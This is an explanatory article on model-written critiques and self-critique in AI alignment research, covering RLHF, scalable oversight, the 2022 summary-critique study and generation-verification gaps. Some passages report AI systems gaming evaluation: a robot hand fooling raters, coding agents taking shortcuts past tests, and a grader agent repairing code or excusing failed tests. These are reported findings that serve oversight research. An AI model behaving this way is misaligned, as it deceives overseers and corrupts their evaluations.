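# Model-written critiques and self-critique: from helping human evaluators to improving a model's own answers

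## Why people need help judging AI answers, and what a critique is

In research on language models, a critique is a text that points out specific flaws in an answer. A person can write one, and so can a model given a question and an answer. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed model-written critiques to help people judge work they cannot fully check. Researchers also gave critiques to the model that had written the answer so that it could write a better one. The idea of helping human judges grew out of chatbot training, which relies heavily on human judgement.

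### Training on human ratings

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it continues a prompt with whatever is likely to come next, even if that is false, biased or unhelpful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as currently the dominant technique for correcting this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Second, the model produced several answers to each prompt, contractors ranked them, and another model, called the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Third, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored more highly.

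The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training fits these numbers so that, for two answers a and b to the same prompt,

P(rater prefers a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal numbers mean even odds. A gap of 2 means that a rater should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is correct. The numbers come from raters' preferences, and raters prefer what looks good to them in the time they have. If they regularly miss a flaw, the reward model learns to score flawed answers highly, and the language model learns to produce more of them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to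 grasp it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let the raters judge depth.

A program of three lines can fool a rater in the same way. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper that introduced the code critic CriticGPT, give an example in which a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. Lightly rewritten, the faulty answer looks like this:

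```python
def n_lists(n):
    empty = []
    return [empty] * n
```

A rater who runs `n_lists(3)` gets what looks like three empty lists, but they are the same list repeated three times. Adding a 5 to the first also adds it to the other two, which will break any program that needs to fill them separately. A correct version would return `[list() for _ in range(n)]`, which makes a new list on every pass. Someone who runs both versions and only looks at the output will see no difference, and may well prefer the faulty one because it is easier to read.

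### Scalable oversight

A rater who knows how Python handles lists might miss this bug because they were in a hurry. Another rater might never have heard of the problem and would miss it however much time they had. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and people's inability to judge difficult tasks well as a fundamental limit of the method.

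Research on scalable oversight addresses both problems, though its definitions have shifted from evaluators' lack of time towards their lack of skill. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, focused on time. A developer might want to train a cleaning robot on how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours, but nobody can supply that judgement for every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, combine the two concerns in a recent formulation, where an overseer with limited means must evaluate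 and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources than it does. The aim in all three is to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge without help.

Three proposals from 2018 would get that help from AI itself:

- In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of the current model, and the model then trains on the combined answers.
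- In debate, the proposal of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) in *AI safety via debate*, two models argue before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
- In recursive reward modelling, from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, each trained agent helps the user evaluate the next one, for instance by summarising the plot when the next agent's task is to write a novel.

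Critique already appears in two of these papers. Irving and colleagues observe that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human judge to notice, and imagine a system that learns both to answer questions and to point out flaws in answers. But a claimed flaw can also be too hard to judge, so somebody then has to point out a flaw in that claim, and so on. They propose debate as a way to continue this exchange until a person can decide. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to break an evaluation into parts while another criticises the proposal by naming what it leaves out.

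Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied critique separately from these larger schemes and trained models to write critiques of summaries. They say the approach depends on people finding it easier to check the help than to check the answer. This clearly holds for `n_lists`. A rater who has read that all the entries are the same list can confirm it with one line of code, whereas a rater with no hint has to think of the possibility first. Leike and colleagues compare this to a well-known asymmetry in computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick.

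The assumption that answers are easier to check than to produce doesn't always hold. A bare yes or no is about as hard to check as to produce, though Leike and colleagues think that also asking for an explanation makes checking easier again. Saunders and colleagues give a worse case, in which a person has to assess a plan for solving climate change. That person may need answers to complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate. Help with those questions can be as hard to judge as the plan.

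Oversight methods of this kind are still mostly confined to research. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no known documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

### What counts as a critique

The generator is the model that writes the answer under review. A critic is a model prompted or trained to write critiques. The critic may be a separate model or the generator itself, and a generator's critique of its own answer is called a self-critique. For `n_lists`, a good critique might read, "Every entry refers to the same list, so a change to one changes them all." This identifies the fault and its location. Several other tools also assess answers, but their output for the same function would look quite different.

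A score might be 2 out of 7. It ranks the function below others, and leaves the reader to work out why.

A discriminator is a model that says whether an answer is good or bad without giving a reason. Its verdict would be "flawed", perhaps with a probability. Saunders and colleagues calculate that probability by dividing the weight the model puts on the word "yes" by its combined weight on "yes" and "no". A verdict of 0.9 is useful to someone who has a hundred functions to sort, but a rater who ran the code and saw three empty lists must either trust the number or ignore it.

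A reward model also returns a number, say −1.3 for the faulty function and 0.9 for the correct one. Only the difference between the two scores is meaningful. By the formula above, a difference of 2.2 predicts that a rater would choose the correct version nine times in ten. Since the model was trained on raters' choices, it will tend to miss the bugs those raters missed.

A formal proof check is the strictest of these tools. Someone specifies in a formal language what the program must do, and software verifies a proof that the program does it. A successful check guarantees that the program meets its specification, which no critique can do. But if the specification requires only that `n_lists(n)` return n empty lists, the faulty program meets it and would pass the check. To catch the bug, the specification must also require that the lists be distinct, and anyone who thinks to add that requirement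 has already thought of the bug. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that formal tools still depend on people to confirm that the inputs are well specified.

Marro and colleagues also give the most exact definition of a critique. They define it as a claim about an answer, together with a witness that lets a verifier test the claim by looking at only a small part of the answer. In the `n_lists` example, the claim is that the entries share one list, and the witness is the instruction to put a 5 in the first entry and print the rest. A verifier with a limited budget of effort then rules the critique upheld, rejected or unresolved. If the verifier never upholds a bad witness, an upheld critique proves that the answer is wrong. When critics find nothing, the answer may still be wrong, because other critics or a larger budget might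 have exposed an error.

Most researchers use the word "critique" more loosely, which is reasonable because many real faults can't be shown with a clear counterexample. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarises the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. This is a fair complaint, but no counterexample can settle whether the omission matters. Critiques can also be true but trivial. One of the sample critiques that McAleese and colleagues show for the faulty function is that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive.

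In practice, critics often mix these outputs. In a summarisation experiment in *Critique-RL* (2025), the critic gives comments, a quality score from 1 to 10 and suggestions for improvement in one text. The distinction still matters for training. *Critique to Verify* (2025) argues that it is difficult to train models to check solutions because the labels mark each solution only as right or wrong, without explaining why a wrong one fails.

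### Six tasks around one answer

Saunders and colleagues broke the work of answering, judging and revising into six tasks, and trained the same model on all of them.

| Task | Input | Output | Example with `n_lists` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Question | An answer | The faulty function |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? | Yes |
| Critique | Question, answer | A critique | "Every entry refers to the same list" |
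| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes, but no for a critique that claims the function crashes when n is 0 |
| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | A new answer that addresses the critique | The version that makes a new list each time |
| Direct refinement | Question, answer | A new, better answer | A rewrite, which may or may not remove the bug |

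Critiqueability is another name for the discriminator's task. The critic in this design always produces a complaint when asked, even about a perfect answer, so one can use the critiqueability score to decide whether to request a critique and the helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it.

Refinement means writing a new version of an answer, with or without a critique to work from. Refinement without a critique is called direct refinement. If a model writes a better answer after reading a critique, the critique may have helped, or the model may simply have benefited from a second attempt. Experimenters can't tell which without comparing the result to direct refinement.

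Saunders and colleagues trained one model on everything so that the critic would have whatever knowledge the generator had. That way, if the critic failed to report a flaw, the cause could not simply be a difference in ability between two models.

### Two readers for the same critique

McAleese and colleagues divide earlier research by who or what reads the critique. In work on scalable oversight, a human judge reads it, and the aim is to try to make that person's verdict more accurate. In work on self-correction, the model uses extra computation to critique its own work and improve its final answer.

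The human judge is often a rater in RLHF. A rater who reads the comment on `n_lists` can run the suggested test and mark the function down. That lower rating helps train the reward model, which is then used to train the generator, so the critique changes the generator only through a person's decision. Even with help, people will not be able to do this for every output. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects such oversight to stay too expensive for that in very powerful models, and describes cheaper AI judges doing most of the work, as reward models in training and as monitors after release. Other human judges play no part in training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a model is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one answer.

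When the critique goes back to the generator, the generator uses it to write a refinement, and no person has to be involved. A developer can do this with prompts alone or use the refinements for further training. The method succeeds if the answer improves, even if nobody gets better at judging answers.

A bad critique causes different harm when a rater uses it to judge an answer than when a generator uses it to revise one. Suppose a critique falsely claims that `n_lists` crashes when n is 0. A careful rater can try it, see that it returns an empty list, and reject the complaint, but a tired one may accept it and mark the function down for a fault it doesn't have. A generator that accepts the complaint will add code to handle a crash that never happens, and may leave the shared list unfixed.

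## The first experiment: critiques that help people find flaws in summaries

Researchers can measure how often people accept a false complaint, and how often a true one shows them a flaw they would have missed. Saunders and colleagues measured both in a study OpenAI published in June 2022. Their critic critiqued summaries, and McAleese and colleagues later applied the same basic design to code.

### The task and the training data

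The task was topic-based summarisation, which means summarising what a text says about one subject instead of the whole text. Labellers, who were contractors OpenAI paid by the hour, each read a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web article and wrote up to eight questions about it, such as "What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990?" They also answered each question, usually in two to ten sentences. OpenAI asked for questions that a keyword search couldn't answer. Labellers typically added one question about something the text never mentions, for which the right response is "No answer". The final collection had more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 texts.

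The researchers gathered data in rounds, because most of the tasks need something that a model has already written. Labellers began by writing questions and answers, and a model learned to imitate the answers. Labellers then rated that model's answers from 1 to 7 and criticised them. They were instructed to name one flaw per critique and to avoid vague complaints such as "This answer could be better". They also rated each critique's severity as minor, medium, major or critical, with each level intended to be about twice as bad as the one below. Any answer rated below 7 needed at least one critique, so the researchers could treat an answer with no critiques as flawless and get yes-or-no labels for flaws without a separate labelling step. In the last round, a model trained on all of this data wrote between 8 and 16 critiques per answer, and labellers marked the helpful ones. The final training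 set for topic-based summaries held about 15,000 human critiques and 42,000 judgements of helpfulness.

The researchers trained five pretrained models of varying ability to imitate these human examples, without reinforcement learning. They trained each model on every task so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the generator. A weaker critic might miss flaws in the generator's answers, and a stronger one may not exist when the generator is already the best model available. Even a critic with the same knowledge may fail to express that knowledge in its critiques, which the study tried to measure separately.

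### Eight critiques or none

For the main experiment, the researchers used texts of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than any in training, because they expected help to make more difference on longer texts. Each labeller saw a question and a summary and had to write as many different critiques as they could think of. They had no time limit, but the instructions told them to read only as much of the text as they needed. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7.

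Each question came with three summaries:

- one from the best model, which also wrote all the critiques in the experiment;
- one that a labeller had written honestly;
- one that the same labeller had written to mislead, with a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect.

Six labellers worked on each question. Three reviewed one summary each without help, and the other three did the same with help from the model. The labellers with help saw up to eight critiques, with duplicates removed and the model's estimate of how helpful each one was shown next to it. They could click a button to copy a critique into their list and then edit it.

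Labellers with help found about 50% more critiques, and the increase appeared for all three kinds of summary. Labellers without help found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries and gave the summaries an average rating of 5.6. Those with help criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Labellers with help took about as long as those without, apart from the extra time needed to write more critiques.

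An earlier trial also tested a shorter list of four critiques:

| Help | Minutes per summary | Critiques found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| 4 critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| 8 critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 |

Going from four critiques to eight cost labellers less than half a minute and nearly doubled the gain.

The extra critiques were mostly about minor flaws. These rose the most, along with complaints that a summary had left something out, but labellers also found somewhat more major and critical flaws and more factual errors. The researchers say that some of the critiques labellers found with help were nit-picky.

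Labellers also relied heavily on the model. They copied about as many critiques from it as the unassisted labellers found in total, and edited only 15.3% of those they copied. Combined with the 50% increase, this implies that labellers with help came up with only about half as many critiques of their own. This matters if the model misses an important flaw, because the person may now pay less attention to it too. In one published sample, a story's narrator finds a co-worker lying beside a golf cart. An unassisted labeller noticed that the model's summary used "walks" when the narrator actually runs to the cart, called this a major error and gave the summary 4 out of 7. The labeller with help copied a single vague critique about extraneous information and gave it 6. These were two different people, so the case proves little, but losses of this kind may not show up in averages.

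### Planted flaws

Labellers would also report more critiques and give lower ratings if they believed whatever the model wrote. Ordinary summaries have no answer key to rule this out, and a misleading critique of a good summary can look valid.

The misleading summaries provided a key. Their writers had to produce something that was clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to catch, and they recorded the flaw themselves. A labeller who accepts every plausible complaint will collect more critiques, but that habit turns up the planted flaw only if the model has actually reported it. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, which makes the 18-point difference roughly two and a half times its own standard error. That is good evidence of a real effect, though its size is uncertain. (The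 study's own summary puts the gain at 50%, while these two figures work out at two-thirds.)

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the other critiques were valid. They accepted 73% of those from unassisted labellers and 71% of those from assisted labellers. Assistance raised the number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96, with little loss of accuracy. But because assisted labellers wrote more critiques, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary (calculated from the published figures).

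In one of the published samples, the help worked as intended. The honest summary said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by the police service and its own staff, and the misleading version replaced the police service with judges. The labeller without help complained that the summary left out other duties but didn't notice the false claim about judges. The labeller with help copied a critique that identified the claim and marked it as a major error. Yet both labellers gave the summary 5 out of 7, so a reward model trained on those ratings would have learned nothing from the discovery.

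In another sample, a labeller took an honest summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's work and deleted the last sentence, which said that it handles almost 50 responsibilities. Neither reader noticed the omission. The reader with help copied a critique about the status of the customs division, and the model had given that critique a helpfulness score of just 0.04.

The planted flaws also varied in difficulty. In two of the ten published samples, the misleading summary was just "No answer" to a question that the text does answer, and the unassisted labellers spotted both. If such blank answers were common, people must have caught the subtle flaws less than 27% of the time. People also planted all of these flaws by hand, and a model trained to please raters might make different kinds of mistakes, which this test would not cover.

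A larger gap in the evidence is that RLHF depends on people choosing the better of two answers, and finding flaws is only part of that. The researchers first tested critiques on this kind of comparison. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the truth and checked whether critiques brought a single labeller's judgement closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. Critiques written by the model made labellers faster, but the small gain in accuracy could have been noise. The researchers dropped this design because detecting an effect took far more labelling. The study therefore shows that model-written critiques help people find flaws, but does not establish whether they help people pick the better answer.

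The weaker result for the model's critiques fits with a direct test of their quality. The researchers collected answers in which people had found flaws, and asked labellers whether critiques of those answers were helpful. Labellers found the trained critic's critiques helpful more often than those from a version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, that had only been prompted to write critiques. They found human critiques helpful substantially more often than either model's.

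### Larger models and their own mistakes

A better generator makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to see. If critics improved more slowly than generators, they would become less helpful as people needed more help finding mistakes.

To test this, Saunders and colleagues had their models criticise one another's summaries as well as their own. Labellers could find no flaw in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% for the weakest. Even among the summaries where labellers found a flaw, those from larger models were harder to critique. A larger generator therefore lowered the share of helpful critiques from a given critic, while a larger critic raised the share for a given generator. In self-critique, where the generator and critic grow together, the share still rose because the critic's improvement more than made up for the harder summaries.

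This is encouraging, but labellers decided which critiques were helpful, and larger models may simply write more convincing ones. Labellers agreed only about 75% of the time when ranking critiques by helpfulness. The researchers therefore also used four artificial tasks that a program can mark. In one, the model adds two six-digit numbers and the critic must name a wrong digit and its correct value. In another, the model sorts a list of words alphabetically and the critic must point out a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, or a missing or extra word. The trend was broadly similar on these tasks but less clear.

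The researchers had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend", and didn't know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the generator and the critic. That is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning on human ratings is the process expected to produce hidden flaws. Their models had learned only by imitating people, so they had never been rewarded for answers whose flaws a rater missed.

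### What researchers made of it at the time

That December, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, called the 50% increase a "surprisingly strong result", since the model was not superhuman at summarising and the task was not hard for people. The result made Leike much more optimistic about recursive reward modelling, the plan to have trained models help people evaluate the next ones. Leike also offered two explanations that would make the result less impressive. The labellers may not have been very careful, or models that aren't very smart may still be good at noticing random flaws.

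The experiment's design gives some support to the suggestion about careless labellers. The critic had learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of labellers it was now helping, and the researchers describe this as a way to make them more careful. They also thought it was unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. So the critic probably helped by making up for limited time and attention, which Casper and colleagues count as the tractable part of the problem. The experiment offers much less evidence about tasks that people can't judge however carefully they look. In its announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI acknowledges that people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one, and calls for tests on much harder tasks.

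OpenAI nevertheless included the result in *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), a plan with three parts: training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate, and training models to do alignment research. The critique result appeared in the second part, next to a model that summarised the chapters of a book so that people could judge a summary of the whole. The plan also warned that AI help could amplify even subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant. The summary experiment faced this risk because all eight critiques came from one model. If that model tended to overlook some type of flaw, more critiques from it might not help.

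People also had to write thousands of critiques before the model could write useful ones, and each critique would take longer on harder tasks. Sherburn, Saunders and Gray tried to reduce this work in *Bootstrapping models to critique chain-of-thought rationales for n-digit arithmetic problems*. They showed a model a few example critiques and had it criticise many sums whose working contained an error. They kept the critiques that led to the right total, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. On one-digit sums, this needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer human examples than the ordinary method. But the method depends on a program being able to check the total, and no comparable check exists for a summary.

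## Knowing that an answer is wrong and being able to say why

Saunders and colleagues defend self-critique on the grounds that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that if a model understands a flaw well enough to criticise it, it might be expected to have avoided it. Both uses of critique depend on their answer, because a critic with the same knowledge as the generator can only help a rater, or help the generator revise, if checking an answer reveals something that writing it did not.

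### The argument, step by step

The idea that checking is easier than doing contains three separate claims, and self-critique needs all of them:

1. The model can tell good answers from bad ones more reliably than it can write good ones.
2. When the model can tell that an answer is bad, it can also say what is wrong with it.
3. The reader can check that complaint with less effort than it would take to find the flaw alone.

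People sometimes defend the whole argument by supporting only the claim about the reader. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that confirming a bug another model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. That was true of `n_lists`, but this helps only if the other model can find the bug and describe it.

Puzzles are the clearest examples of answers that are easier to check than to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve and almost no effort to check. The same is true of 3-SAT, one of the artificial tasks that Saunders and colleagues used. The model gets a logic formula made of short clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Their example has nine variables and so 512 possible settings, and each extra variable doubles that number. Checking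 a proposed setting takes one pass through the clauses, and checking a critique takes even less work because the critique points to a single clause. In the example, the model set g to true and both f and a to false, and the critique names the clause "not g, or f, or a". All three parts are false, so the clause fails and the answer is wrong, whatever the rest of the formula contains.

Computer scientists call problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way NP, and those that are also quick to solve P. Most believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P. Saunders and colleagues use this distinction as an analogy for oversight, in which the person is a computer with limited time and the model is one with unlimited time. People who train a model by demonstrating answers can cover only problems they can solve, while judging answers lets them cover problems whose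 solutions they can check. Judging critiques takes them one level further, to questions of the form "is there an answer that no valid critique defeats?" For example, nobody can quickly check the design of a secure system against every possible attack, but a person may be able to check any single attack that a critic proposes.

The analogy supports the claim about the reader, but it is weak evidence on whether a real language model can recognise its own errors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines that more directly. It studies reward models that score an answer by how much more likely a language model has become to write it since training began, and proves that such a model can rank right answers above wrong ones without becoming good at producing them. It is therefore possible for a model to recognise an error that it would almost always make. For example,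 if training raises the chance of a correct answer from one in a million to two in a million and makes the wrong answers slightly less likely, the correct answer now scores higher than the wrong ones, but the model would still need about half a million attempts on average to write it.

Checking can also take less computation than answering, even when it is no more accurate. In an experiment in *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o either answered 181 maths problems itself or checked a much smaller model's answers. Accuracy was the same, but GPT-4o used 483 tokens (word fragments) per problem when answering and 193 when checking.

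### Where the argument may fail

The puzzles above belong to a class that computer scientists defined by how easy the solutions are to check, so they aren't evidence that checking is easy in general. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Finding a file that matches a given fingerprint is very hard, but checking a proposed file is easy. If the task is instead to compute the fingerprint, the obvious way to check the result is to compute it again.

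Flaws are harder to recognise in essays. Suppose an essay on whether a city should ban cars from its centre never mentions how disabled residents would get around. Every sentence in it may be true, so a reader has to think of disabled residents to notice the problem. The writer failed to do this, and a critic with the same knowledge may fail in the same way. Most readers will see the point immediately once somebody names the omission, but it is uncertain whether the model can recognise the flaw at all.

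A critique of a subtle design flaw can also be hard for the reader to check. Suppose a booking system checks whether a seat is free and then records the sale as a separate step. It passes every test with one customer but sells the same seat twice when two people click at once. If a critic describes those two clicks, the reader can test them. But the reader has no quick test for a complaint that the design will be too expensive to change in five years, and judging that complaint may take as much expertise as judging the design.

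Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Wei says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but checking that it works is quick. That is true of what a visitor can see, such as whether photos load, but not of how the site stores passwords. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* treats the ease of checking work as the main source of its author's disagreement with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the amplification and debate proposals. On the post's account, Christiano thinks that solutions are generally easy to verify, which would mean that people can safely delegate most kinds of work. The author doubts this even for ordinary household goods. A buyer can tell at once that a desk chair holds their weight, but may never find out that another chair would have spared them years of back pain.

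### Measuring the gaps

Saunders and colleagues tested the two claims about the model by comparing its abilities to generate, discriminate and critique. An answer, a verdict and a critique have no obvious common scale. Their solution was to use each ability to produce or choose an answer, and then to measure how good that answer was:

- **Generator (G):** the model writes one answer.
- **Discriminator (D):** the model writes two answers and keeps the one that its own discriminator scores higher.
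- **Critique (C):** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and keeps the answer with the less serious problem.

The GD gap is how much better D does than G, the GC gap is how much better C does than G, and the CD gap is how much better D does than C. Choosing between two answers is best-of-N with N set to 2. Both answers are to the same question, so the discriminator gains nothing from knowing which questions are hard.

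In an example with invented numbers, the generator is right 60% of the time, and its two attempts are independent. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the discriminator picks the right one 80% of the time, and a person relying on the critiques does so 70% of the time.

| The two answers | How often | Ends with a right answer: discriminator | Ends with a right answer: critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
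| Both right | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 36% | 36% |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% | 0.8 × 48% = 38.4% | 0.7 × 48% = 33.6% |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | **74.4%** | **69.6%** |

Choosing by coin flip would give 60% accuracy, the same as a single answer, and a perfect judge would give 84%. The GD gap is therefore 14.4 points, the GC gap 9.6 and the CD gap 4.8. The CD gap means that choosing by the model's verdicts would give the right answer 4.8 points more often than choosing by its critiques. The natural interpretation is that the model has some information about which answer is wrong that it leaves out of its critiques.

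In the real experiments, the GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all, which supports the claim that models can recognise some of their own errors. The CD gap was also positive on summaries. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the gap between a model's critiques and its verdicts narrowed with scale.

A flat gap is hard to interpret precisely because its size also depends on the generator's accuracy. If the generator in the example were right 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs would be mixed, and the same two judges would be 1.8 points apart instead of 4.8.

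The results on artificial tasks were mixed. The CD gap was positive on 3-SAT, meaning the models could detect a wrong answer more reliably than they could name the clause it broke. This is surprising because such a critique is about as easy to check as a critique can be, though that doesn't necessarily make it easy to write.

On six-digit addition and a set of multiple-choice reading questions, the gap was negative, meaning critiques did better than verdicts. Saunders and colleagues suspect this is because of their method, in which a person (for summaries) or a program (for the artificial tasks) checks whether each critique is valid. The model can therefore guess at a flaw and have a bad guess rejected, while the discriminator gets no such help. The positive gap on summaries is more striking because critiques fell short there despite this advantage.

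Still, some of that gap may not reflect knowledge of flaws. The researchers suggest that a discriminator might recognise a particular labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's answers tend to be poor. That would improve its verdicts but give a critic nothing to point out. In addition, the ground truth for summaries came from people, who miss flaws.

Writing more critiques reduced the problem but did not remove it. When people saw eight critiques of each answer and went by the most serious, they chose better than with one, but still seemed to do worse than the discriminator. The researchers also ran a test without human judges. They gave their largest model pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries, had it write several critiques of each, and used its estimate of how helpful the best critique was to decide which summary was misleading. Accuracy rose with the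 number of critiques, then appeared to level off below that of the discriminator alone.

### Why not just use the verdict?

Even if verdicts are more accurate than critiques, training on them has a drawback, because a discriminator, like a reward model, tends to miss what its labellers missed. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered yet, so people label the affected code as safe. A critic might, in principle, describe the hole to someone who had never thought of it but could confirm it after reading the description.

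Critique training only works if the model can explain the errors it recognises. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular cat is not a dog. If a model often recognises its errors in the same way, it may be unable to explain them however much critique training it gets.

The GC gap matters too. If a model can write good answers but can't explain why some worse answers are worse, raters who depend on its critiques will give those worse answers high marks, and training will produce more of them. Saunders and colleagues therefore want models to critique at least as well as they generate, and they treat closing the CD gap as a more ambitious goal.

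### The generation-verification gap

Researchers often use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into an exact quantity. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f. A verifier g then scores those answers, and the researchers keep the ones with high scores or give them more weight. Write J(f, g) for the average quality after this step. Then

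gap(f, g) = J(f, g) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, this measures how much a model gains from filtering its own work. In the invented example above, choosing with the discriminator gives a gap of 0.744 − 0.6 = 0.144.

A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however good its verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question, then averages the results. If every question in the example had the same 60% success rate, the relative gap would be 0.144 / 0.4, or 36%.

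They measured these gaps in several families of open models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each answer once. In some runs it labelled the answer correct or incorrect, and in others it gave reasons and then a score. On two sets of maths problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models, even though they got some answers right. For larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, at least with the more stable methods.

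This is compatible with the flat result from 2022 because the two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues used only the verifier's score, so nobody had to understand or accept the reasons behind it. Their measure corresponds to the GD gap. A model can get better at filtering its answers without getting better at explaining to a person what is wrong with the ones it rejects.

The gap also varied greatly with the task. On 3,610 trivia questions, it stayed below one point for every size of Qwen-2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

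The sudoku results were more surprising. Only the largest models gained anything, even on four-by-four grids, which a person can check easily. For Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, filtering raised accuracy from about 9% to 26%, while the three smaller versions gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that the training data included plenty of maths being checked and very little sudoku. If so, whether a model has learned to check a problem may matter more than how hard the problem is to check in theory.

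They also had one model check another's maths. A stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, much as larger generators had made summaries harder to critique. When they repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, perhaps because the filter had discarded unusual but correct answers.

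### Has checking become the harder part?

By 2026 some developers thought that verifying a solution, once easier than producing one, had become harder, at least for coding agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long software tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that producing a complex candidate solution is no longer difficult, and that reliably verifying one is now the harder problem.

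Its main reason is that nobody can directly measure whether code does what the user wanted. Every test or judge is a substitute for that intention, and training teaches a model to exploit the difference. The team wants a check that is practical to run at the scale of training, reflects what the user wants, and holds up against a model trained to score well on it. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Language-model judges cover more, but models learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers judge what users want well and are hard to fool, but they are too expensive to use at scale.

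In one set of training runs, the agent looked up an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team then added a monitor that read the agent's actions and penalised such shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks the agent passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, these figures rely on the same monitor to identify shortcuts, so a pass that used a shortcut it missed would be counted as honest.

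For larger jobs, where an agent writes a whole project from a description, the team had other agents inspect and grade the results. When choosing among up to four candidates, the best grader, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the one that did best on the original project's tests 70.4% of the time. During development, one grader sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests.

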